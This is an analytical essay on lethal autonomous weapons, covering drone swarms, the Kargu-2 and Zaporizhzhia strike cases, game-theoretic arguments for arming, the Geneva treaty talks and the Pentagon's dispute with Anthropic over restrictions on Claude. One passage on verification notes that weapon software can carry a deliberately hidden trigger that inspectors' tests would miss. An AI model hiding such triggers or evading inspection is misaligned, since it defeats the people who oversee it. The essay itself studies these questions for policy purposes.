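The argument changes when an army uses a swarm to attack. Firstpost observes that an army traditionally needs an operator for each drone, which limits how many it can fly. But an attacking army chooses how many drones to launch and when, unlike a ship's crew, which can't choose how many missiles it faces.

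Often only a large attack has any chance of succeeding, because the defenders would shoot down a small one. People can still choose the targets for a large attack if those targets stay still. If an officer needs a minute to assign each drone to a building or a parked aircraft, ten officers can assign 500 drones in 50 minutes, before any of them takes off. This doesn't work for moving targets, where the shortage of people is harder to solve.

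Drones in a large swarm don't have to select their own targets. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones. A researcher said the drones' software let them plan their own flight paths when they were jammed, which is different from choosing what to attack. Hindustan Times notes that nobody outside China has verified the demonstration.

Saxon is more pessimistic. He thinks larger and faster swarms will make human reasoning nearly impossible, and he wants designers to slow weapons to a speed at which people can still apply the law. The obvious military objection is that a slow swarm would lose to a fast one, though that depends on whether rivals build fast ones.

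### What has happened so far

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish rotor drone that carries an explosive charge, is the weapon most often cited as possibly the first to attack people autonomously. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had attacked retreating soldiers of General Khalifa Haftar in 2020, using armed drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2. According to the Panel, operators could program these weapons to attack without a data link. Inhumain, a website about AI, says only that this "may" have been the first such attack, and it is right to be cautious, because the Panel did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or state that one had killed anybody. Even if a drone attacked without a data link, a human could have locked it onto its target first. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later denied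 that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report that, about two years earlier, a manufacturer had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut, Ukraine, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. If so, software made two lethal decisions, though apparently in a one-off test. But the account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer with an interest in showing that such drones work, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

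According to a later article in Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The article adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's hands-off tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that choose their own targets, though a country can test a weapon without fielding it.

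Reports of "autonomous" drones in Ukraine need careful reading. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". Firstpost reported group strikes in which drones received a target zone and determined the timing and method of the attack themselves, but this leaves open who picked the targets. Trabucco and Heller write that Russia's Lancet drone and Ukraine's Punisher both have autonomous functions, but that people normally supervise them and it is unclear whether anyone has used them without supervision.

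The best-documented case is the strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) describes the *New York Times* investigation in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Russian operators programmed a small winged drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Ukrainian officers and experts, software probably chose the propane tanks as the exact target once the drone was near the station. The drone hit a wall instead, and the explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

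Investigators found that about six drones flew in together without transmitting radio signals, and that they had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. This shows that nobody was flying them by remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that it doesn't prove a drone chose its own target. The drone could have been following a preset route.

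The drone's computer is stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said the drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that sells for a few hundred dollars, and that its owners had not encrypted it. Specialists could therefore see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that showed which objects it would recognise and attack. If they read the code correctly, their findings are close to a direct record of the target profile.

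Outsiders have confirmed less than that. The newspaper's reporters photographed modules from two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were but not what their software did. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. IRTAFAX's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні* noted in September that Reuters could not independently verify the reports of fully autonomous Russian drones. Russia has not publicly confirmed those reports. There is good evidence that Russia was testing drones that select their own targets, and somewhat weaker evidence that the fatal drone selected the tanks.

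The software also probably didn't mistake the three victims for soldiers. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the station. A human pilot might have hit the building too. But people had already sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and local air-defence officials say Russia deliberately aimed such tests at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres.

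None of the pressures in the operational argument explains why software had to choose the tank. The petrol station was a fixed target 14 kilometres from the front, and at 30 metres per second the drone needed nearly eight minutes to get there from the front. The Russian operators could have chosen one tank from a photograph before launch and had the software look only for that tank. The risk of jamming may explain why they used a drone without an antenna, but it doesn't explain why they left the final choice of tank to the software. Kramer writes that an AI-guided drone can be more accurate than one programmed to hit coordinates, but a drone that recognised a chosen tank would have the same advantage.

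Vesti.bg's *ООН предупреди за оръжия, които могат да убиват без човешка намеса* (2026) reports that Autonomous Weapons Watch, a project that monitors these weapons, concluded in August 2026 that no system in routine use acted fully autonomously from radar detection to the strike. This fits the rest of the evidence, which consists of tests and isolated incidents. Phalanx seems to be an exception, since it can carry out that whole sequence, but presumably the project doesn't count weapons that a crew supervises. If so, the finding applies only to unsupervised weapons and shouldn't reassure anyone who also objects to supervised ones.

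Future cases may be just as hard to establish. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that finishes a pilot's attack and one that selects its own target can have the same frame, camera and computer. They differ in their software, which investigators can probably read only if they recover it from the wreckage and it isn't encrypted.

### From missiles to people

Nearly everyone accepts that Phalanx may fire without a human approving each target, because there is no time for approval. Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes conclude from this that other weapons may do the same whenever there is no time, even if the target is a person.

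But the lack of time is only part of why Phalanx is acceptable. A missile has nobody in it, so shooting it down is not a lethal decision in the sense used here. A missile also cannot surrender, and an object flying at a ship at 680 metres per second is dangerous whatever anyone intended, so a radar can measure nearly everything relevant to the decision to fire.

When a weapon targets people, circumstances can change after it is activated. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, gives examples in remarks quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*: a fighter may surrender or be wounded, and civilians may enter the area. Speed alone doesn't enable a sensor to detect these changes.

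The surroundings also matter, because a ship's crew at sea knows roughly what should be flying nearby, while an infantry company in a half-evacuated town doesn't know who should be on the street. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operation, rather than autonomy itself, since older autonomous systems had narrow and well-defined uses.

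Even Phalanx makes mistakes under these favourable conditions. In 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx, set to automatic, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse enemy missiles, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. (The crew ejected and survived.)

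The argument from speed is weak when the target is on foot. Saxon mentions guns on the borders of South Korea and Israel that can detect approaching soldiers or infiltrators and respond with lethal force. Someone walking towards such a gun at 1.5 metres per second from 500 metres away takes more than five minutes to reach it. That is enough time to shout a warning and find out whether the person is a soldier, a farmer or a defector.

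A better example for the advocates is a soldier who steps out from behind a wall and fires a rocket at a tank. The crew has perhaps a second or two to react. But the immediate threat is the rocket, and some tanks already have systems that automatically shoot down incoming rockets, much as Phalanx does. Automatically killing the soldier as well requires a further argument, because he has to reload before he can fire again, which gives the crew or the infantry beside the tank some time to decide.

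This limits the argument from speed but doesn't refute it. If a piloted aircraft were diving at a ship in wartime, the ship's crew might have no more time than with a missile, and an automatic weapon that shot it down would be making a lethal decision. It would be hard to tell the crew to wait. But the aircraft would be attacking them at that moment, unlike most of the people an army on the offensive wants to kill.

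### What else can an army do?

Several alternatives to autonomous target selection keep the pilot connected to the drone. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. In 2025 it also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. It relied on these more heavily after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised satellite terminals in February 2026.

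Soldiers have good reasons to want drones that work without a link to a pilot. A reel of cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive or flies less far, and the cable can snag on trees and buildings. Relay drones cost money, and the enemy can shoot them down. A radio signal can also reveal where the pilot is, a risk that a drone without a link avoids. Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets, so a rule that keeps a pilot connected may get that pilot killed.

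The strictest rule for a drone that loses its link to the operator is that it must abort, for instance by crashing into an empty field. A commander will object that the enemy could then stop every attack by switching on a jammer. Losing a few drones this way may not matter, but if an army loses most of them, the weapon is no longer useful. Aborting may also endanger people the strike was meant to protect, such as those in a trench that the targeted gun was about to shell.

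These are good objections to aborting in every case, but they don't show that the drone must choose a target. The pilot could lock on first, and the drone could abort only if the link failed before that. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this purpose and says it raises hit rates two to five times for as little as $150. The company may be overstating the benefit, but suppose the module only doubles the hit rate, from one in five to two in five. An army would then need an average of two and a half drones to hit a vehicle instead of five, and a person would still have chosen the vehicle.

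Lazar's test of necessity compares each option with the less harmful alternatives. An autonomous drone must therefore be compared with a drone that has terminal guidance, not only with one that becomes useless under jamming. Advocates of the autonomous drone have to show how much more an army gains by letting it search for targets itself, and whether that gain is worth the extra risk of hitting the wrong thing. If the target is a bridge or a fuel depot, the gain is close to zero, since somebody can approve the target beforehand.

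The gain is largest when the target moves and nobody can see it from a safe distance. The rocket launchers from the earlier example come out of a forest, fire at a town and drive off within minutes. A piloted drone may not reach them through the jamming, and no one can lock on to a launcher that is still hidden. Here the advocates have a serious argument, because each launcher that escapes can fire at the town again.

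The usual compromise is to limit the area and time in which a weapon can operate, as the ICRC proposes. These limits matter more as weapons become more mobile and work in swarms, two trends that PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) describes. But a shorter operating period is not necessarily safer.

Suppose a civilian lorry uses the forest road every 20 minutes, and the drone mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher. If it searches for three hours, nine lorries pass, and the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. If it searches for ten minutes, the chance falls to about half a per cent. But if launchers appear at random times, a ten-minute search is also much less likely to find one. If the commander sent out many such drones, they could hit about as many lorries for each launcher as before.

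The limit becomes much more useful if the commander has a reason to choose those ten minutes. For example, a radar may have just traced a rocket to that stretch of road, so a launcher is probably still there. A person has then made a fairly specific judgment, even though the drone picks the vehicle. The military disadvantage is that the drone has to be ready and nearby when the radar traces the rocket, or the launcher will be gone.

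This argument is harder to apply to a drone that searches for the launcher's crew after they have left the vehicle, even though the jamming would be just as bad and the men just as hard to see. The launcher is still a weapon after it stops firing, but the men who have left it may be running away, wounded or trying to surrender, and the radar that found the rocket cannot show which.

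## Does a rival's use of autonomous weapons make them necessary?

Supporters of the argument from strategic necessity say that even if few strikes need a weapon that picks its own target, an army without such weapons might lose to an army that has them. They say a government can't wait for a war to find out, because it takes years to build the factories, collect the training data and teach the troops. In 2026, some of the argument's most prominent supporters were in Washington.

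### The case in Washington

On 19 May 2026 a Senate subcommittee questioned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, reports that the chair, Senator Joni Ernst, asked about the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems in large numbers. The Pentagon wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, about 244 times as much. Ernst said the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate".

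Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited what the United States had learned in Iran and "the threat environment", meaning what an adversary could now do. He called China the main adversary and said it was copying American AI models for a fraction of the price and removing their safeguards. He put the American lead at six to twelve months. He thought policy on autonomy would have to change more often in future to keep up with the threat and the technology, while remaining consistent with American values.

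The $55 billion was a request, and presumably much of it would buy drones that people fly or supervise.

The Pentagon also plans to create a US Autonomous Warfare Command. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on 30 September that it would bring together the military's scattered work on drones under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the latest plan, set out in a memo dated 30 November. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind. According to the memo, if Congress passes no legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

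The argument from necessity is that a country that holds back alone does not protect anyone from its rival's weapons, and may invite an attack by looking weak. If Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the slower force loses the initiative, holding back would be even more dangerous. Ukrainians could make this argument with more justification than Americans, since Russia already appears to be testing autonomous drones on Ukrainian cities.

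Michael's examples are less worrying than the weapons opponents have in mind. He wanted machines that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz by themselves, and a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in its first 90 seconds of flight, before it releases decoys. Both may well show that some autonomy is needed, but neither involves a lethal decision, so they do not show that an army needs drones that hunt infantry.

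A general would answer that an army cannot win a war just by shooting down missiles. It eventually has to attack the launchers and the people who operate them, and if the enemy does this faster, defence alone will not be enough. This reply is reasonable, and it shifts the dispute to what each side should do given what it expects the other to do.

### When is it right to arm?

Suppose two rival states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to field weapons that select their own targets. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state, and the same values apply to its rival with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

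| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Arm, if arming alone brings a large advantage | 5 | 2 |
| Arm, if arming alone brings a small advantage | 3 | 2 |

If the advantage is large, each state does better by arming whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms. Both states therefore arm and get 2, although both could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument from strategic necessity is sound in this case. It is no use telling either government that everybody would be better off with restraint, because neither can bring that about by itself.

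An enforceable ban would change this. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors catch a secret programme early enough for the other state to arm too. A state that cheats can expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is 5 − 3*d*, against 4 if it keeps to the ban. Cheating therefore has the lower expected value once *d* is above one third. With these numbers, enforcement doesn't have to be close to perfect, but the necessity remains until that enforcement exists.

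If the advantage is small, the right choice depends on the rival. A state does better by restraining if its rival restrains (4 against 3) and by arming if its rival arms (2 against 0). Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Arming is therefore right only when

4*p* < 2 + *p*,

that is, when *p* is below two thirds. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

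The threshold is high enough that a government should arm even if it thinks its rival will probably show restraint. With *p* at 0.6, its expected payoff is 2.6 from arming and 2.4 from restraint. If the rival reasons the same way, both arm and get 2, even though both preferred mutual restraint and neither wanted an advantage over the other.

In a stag hunt, then, the necessity consists largely of each side's beliefs about the other, which are based partly on what the other does. A Chinese official who reads that the Pentagon has asked for 244 times as much money will presumably think American restraint less likely. If China arms as a result, Michael will have been right about the threat environment, partly because of the American request.

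Restraint is harder for a state with several rivals. Suppose it has four, each with an independent 0.9 probability of not arming, and that a single armed rival is enough to make the state's restraint disastrous. The probability that none of the four arms is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so the state could have reason to arm even if it trusted each rival a good deal.

Which game the great powers are in depends partly on how long an advantage in autonomous weapons lasts. Hegseth's staff call their work Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights in armour. Hegseth compared the longbows to cheap drones that can destroy expensive older weapons. But the United States has the largest stock of expensive older weapons, so its position is more like that of the French, and it has some reason to prefer that no country gets the new ones.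 Vincent also points out that France eventually won the war, around 1453. Michael describes the American lead in AI as roughly an advantage that a rival can copy within a year, which makes its payoff look more like a 3 than a 5.

A lead of a few months in autonomous weapons could decide a war that began during those months. A ban on autonomy also would not restore the advantage that American ships and tanks once had, because cheap drones with human pilots would still threaten them. Nobody has good estimates of what each side would gain or lose, and governments may well value those outcomes differently. A rival's use of autonomous weapons makes them necessary only if the advantage is large or trust is low, so this uncertainty is a reason to distrust anyone who says flatly that a rival leaves no choice.

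### What would an inspector have to find?

Verification helps in a stag hunt too, by warning a state that has restrained. If the state learns of its rival's programme in time to arm as well, it gets 2 instead of 0. With *d* now as the chance of such a warning, restraint is worth 4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*), and it is the better choice when

*p* > (2 − 2*d*) / (3 − 2*d*).

If there is no chance of warning, a state needs at least a two-thirds probability that its rival will show restraint, as before. That minimum falls to one half with an even chance of warning, and to one sixth with a 0.9 chance. In the last case, a state could show restraint even if it thought its rival very likely to cheat.

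Raising *d* to 0.9 would be hard. Cold War treaties limited missile launchers and submarines, which satellites could count. But a permitted drone and a banned one may differ only in their software, so an inspector would have to establish what the software could do and that nobody would replace it after the inspection.

Reading the program may not be enough either, because a modern image recogniser usually has no line of code that lists what to attack. Its response to a picture depends on millions of numbers set during training, so an inspector can only show it pictures and see what happens. The software could pass a hundred thousand such tests and still respond to something nobody tried, including a signal that its makers deliberately hid in it.

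States also have a legitimate reason to refuse such inspections, even when they are complying. An enemy that learns from an inspection exactly how a weapon recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one.

Some partial methods avoid this. A state could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its approved software, a short string that anyone holding the program can compute but that doesn't reveal the program. After a disputed strike, investigators could compute the fingerprint of any software they found in the wreckage and compare the two. Weapons could also keep sealed logs of who approved each attack. These methods would catch some violations, but only after people had died and only if the computer survived. Someone trustworthy would still have to check that the approved software was permissible. Investigators were lucky in Zaporizhzhia, and encryption could defeat them in other cases.

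The ease of changing software also reduces the harm from being deceived. If one state can convert its drones overnight, so can the other, provided that it has kept suitable software ready. Pessimists usually leave this out when they conclude that nobody should sign a ban because nobody can verify it. If this ability to respond raises the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1.5, restraint is better when 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 2 + *p*, and the threshold falls from two thirds to one third without any inspections.

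Two rival armies that could convert to autonomous weapons within hours would make each other nervous, because each would have a reason to convert first in a crisis. Relying on untested software in the first week of a war would also be risky. Keeping that software ready requires most of the research that the strategic argument is used to justify, although it does not require fielding the weapons.

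### What states agreed in September

A treaty could reduce the need for autonomous weapons by penalizing governments that cheat and by giving each government a reason to expect restraint from its rivals. The Geneva talks have so far done little toward either.

The Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on a "set of elements", draft provisions for a future instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed version in September 2026, according to the United Nations' unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements characterise the weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, and set out related prohibitions and regulations. They require enough "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Users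 must be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The elements also include measures on reducing risk and on accountability.

States removed several provisions from the text in the last week of the UN talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, adds that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

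The loss of traceability matters most for verification. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to attack something, which the sealed logs would make possible. States also cut the reference to international law in general, leaving only the law of war, so the text no longer covers human-rights law, which governs the police.

According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted the elements but said that the words on control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control at every stage of a weapon's use. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria, by contrast, wanted to negotiate from what remained, though it complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

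By then 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55 per cent). The parties customarily decide by consensus, so a single one can block a decision that the majority supports.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In its previous session, the Assembly had asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, approved a new resolution calling for the negotiations themselves. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* gives the vote as 163 in favour and five against, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and the abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The full Assembly votes on the committee's texts later, usually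 in December, and its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

A government can't learn much from the 163 votes about whether its rivals will show restraint, because the votes that matter to it are among the other fourteen.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the convention ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

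In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed over the week. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early on, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand. The majority then gave up on any protocol and offered "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

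Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were still in the text at about two in the morning but had been removed by half past three. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed him to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both countries. But RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) cites diplomats who told the Guardian that the Russians stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The two accounts are consistent if Washington opposed binding rules but was content with a vague text, and Moscow disliked even that.

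Observers disagree about how much the mandate is worth. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Anews reports that the experts may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called the mandate "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Nakamitsu is right that the wording allows for a binding instrument, but the conference left any party able to veto a protocol in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026.

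### Which weapons would a treaty ban?

Much of the dispute in Geneva was about procedure. The main proposals themselves would leave many autonomous weapons legal. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently foresee, and those designed or used to target people directly.

For the rest, the ICRC (2026) recommended in August allowing autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature". Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of what it is, like a tank or a missile, or because of how someone uses it, like a school where soldiers have set up a headquarters. The proposed rule would let a weapon search for tanks but leave decisions about schools to humans. This makes sense because a camera can recognise a tank but can't see what is happening under a school's roof.

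Michael's interceptor and mine-hunter, like Phalanx, would probably be lawful under these proposals if they were predictable enough. A drone that searched a forest road for rocket launchers could also be lawful, within limits on area and time. A drone that targeted the crew after they had left the launcher would be banned. Anyone who opposes the bans on grounds of strategic necessity therefore has to defend that kind of drone or unpredictable weapons, and the examples from the Senate hearing don't support either.

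Russia's delegate said in September that the law of war already applies in full to these weapons, that there were no "convincing arguments" for additional prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. He also claimed that the weapons could greatly reduce the harm of war. The United States also refuses binding limits and maintains that autonomy can help protect civilians. Israel has argued in earlier rounds that existing law is enough. These governments are arguing that new rules are unnecessary, which is different from arguing that rivals make the weapons necessary, though a government may use whichever argument suits its audience.

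Existing law also restrains rival states less than it seems to. It forbids a commander to attack civilians, but it gives a rival government no way to know which weapons the commander's army will field. Two states could therefore both obey the law of war and still arm against each other.

Other weapons-making countries were hardly keener. According to The Insider, which also relays the Guardian's reporting, Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye wanted only a political document. None of them was among the five countries that voted no in October, so support for negotiations was weaker than the 163 votes suggest.

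A political document can be useful in a stag hunt, where each state prefers mutual restraint, because a public promise may be enough to raise the other state's *p* above two thirds. If the promise specifies exactly what a state will not do, others also know what to watch for. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would sign the document and arm anyway. So the American offer of a non-binding instrument makes most sense if the United States thinks it is in a stag hunt, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its rivals leave it no choice.

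An American negotiator could reasonably reply that a binding treaty would restrain the United States more than Russia, because the Pentagon's lawyers would enforce it against the Pentagon, while nobody in Moscow would enforce it against the Russian army. The United States could also drop a non-binding political document quickly if the other side cheated. This objection is serious for a treaty without verification, but weaker for one that lets its members withdraw if a rival breaks it.

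China, the rival that Michael named, abstained in October but was open to a protocol in November, according to the Guardian. That openness may not mean much. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which few armies want. Ukraine was also willing to support a protocol, even while Russia was attacking it and testing autonomous weapons on it, but a country risks little by supporting a protocol in Geneva when everyone expects Russia to reject it.

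Still, Washington could have tested China's willingness by proposing a draft agreement, and the Americans did report that Xi Jinping and Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons when they met during the APEC summit. Before a state claims that its rival will never agree, it should at least have proposed specific terms and had them rejected.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 the parties to the same convention adopted Protocol IV, which bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Hardly any army had fielded such weapons, but the United States had been developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale. The United States could therefore have made the same argument from strategic necessity, since a rival had the weapon. Both countries joined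 the ban, and nobody has documented large-scale use of such lasers since.

The protocol bans lasers meant to blind people but lets armies keep lasers for aiming, measuring and communicating. It has no inspectors, and they could not easily tell a banned laser from a permitted one by looking at it, since a powerful laser for measuring distance can also blind people. Opponents who say that a ban on autonomous weapons would be worthless without verification have to explain why the ban on blinding lasers was not worthless.

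The obvious explanation is that armies gave up very little by forgoing blinding lasers. A soldier who can point a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. In the game's terms, being the only side with blinding lasers was worth about as much as neither side having them. An autonomous weapon that can find infantry despite jamming is worth far more to an army at war. Doctors can also recognise the retinal burns that blinding lasers cause, but a dead soldier's wounds don't show whether a pilot or a program chose him as a target.

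The ICRC's ban on targeting people is the proposal that most resembles Protocol IV, because it singles out one use of a technology and leaves the rest alone. A total ban on autonomous weapons would ask navies to give up Phalanx, and they would refuse. But the resemblance gets weaker with every month in which armies use the weapons and come to depend on them. RBC-Ukraine notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating a weapon in thirty years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.)

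Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to a possible way round the vetoes, a procedure in the convention that lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Adopting anything there would probably still take consensus. Willing states could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as they did in 1997 with the Ottawa Convention, which banned anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined it, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

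Under that treaty, most members destroyed their stocks, and the trade in the mines nearly stopped. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving it. Each of them borders Russia, which never joined, and each said that the Russian threat had changed its security. This was a plain appeal to strategic necessity, and the treaty could not address the threat because it did not bind Russia. Poland could make the same argument about a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia had not joined. The argument would be much weaker if the United States made it about China, at least until someone has offered China a draft treaty and China has refused to sign it.

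## Should a possible emergency be permitted in advance?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often begin with an extreme case, such as a missile that will destroy a city unless a machine shoots it down. Almost nobody objects to letting the machine fire. Supporters then argue that the army needs general permission to use such machines, because nobody knows when an extreme case will come or what it will look like.

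A government can respond to an extreme case in several ways. It can excuse one act afterwards, permit a narrow class of acts beforehand, or permit everything that the law doesn't already forbid. An incoming missile is a good reason to permit missile defence. Permitting everything lawful requires a further argument, which the Pentagon made in 2025 and 2026 against Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude.

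### A question about missiles

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

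Emil Michael, who ran the negotiations for the Pentagon, tested the ban on autonomous warfare with hypothetical attacks. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the best known of these, in which Anthropic was asked whether it would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon it should check with the company if such an attack were under way. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract the company had proposed allowed missile defence and similar uses.

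Other accounts differ in the details. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* quotes a defence official who described a single nuclear missile and placed the meeting in January 2026. In a court declaration, Michael dated the meeting to 4 December 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the missiles left 90 seconds to act, and that Anthropic's team thought this might deserve an exception but wanted him to call every time he needed one. He said 20 people in the room could confirm it.

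If Amodei did propose a telephone call while missiles were in the air, Michael was right to be alarmed. But in a podcast that aired the same week, Michael said that Anthropic had answered the missile question with "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", and had offered another for a drone swarm. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his reply, that "exceptions doesn't work", because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. His main objection was to having exceptions at all. The two sides disagree about the telephone call, but agree that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence.

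On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

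The Pentagon offered a compromise text at the end, but Anthropic refused it. A company spokesperson complained that the text's legal language would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will" (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

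### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising official views on AI. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also found the memo hard to reconcile with an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, in which he wrote of draft contract language, "I think we are very close here."

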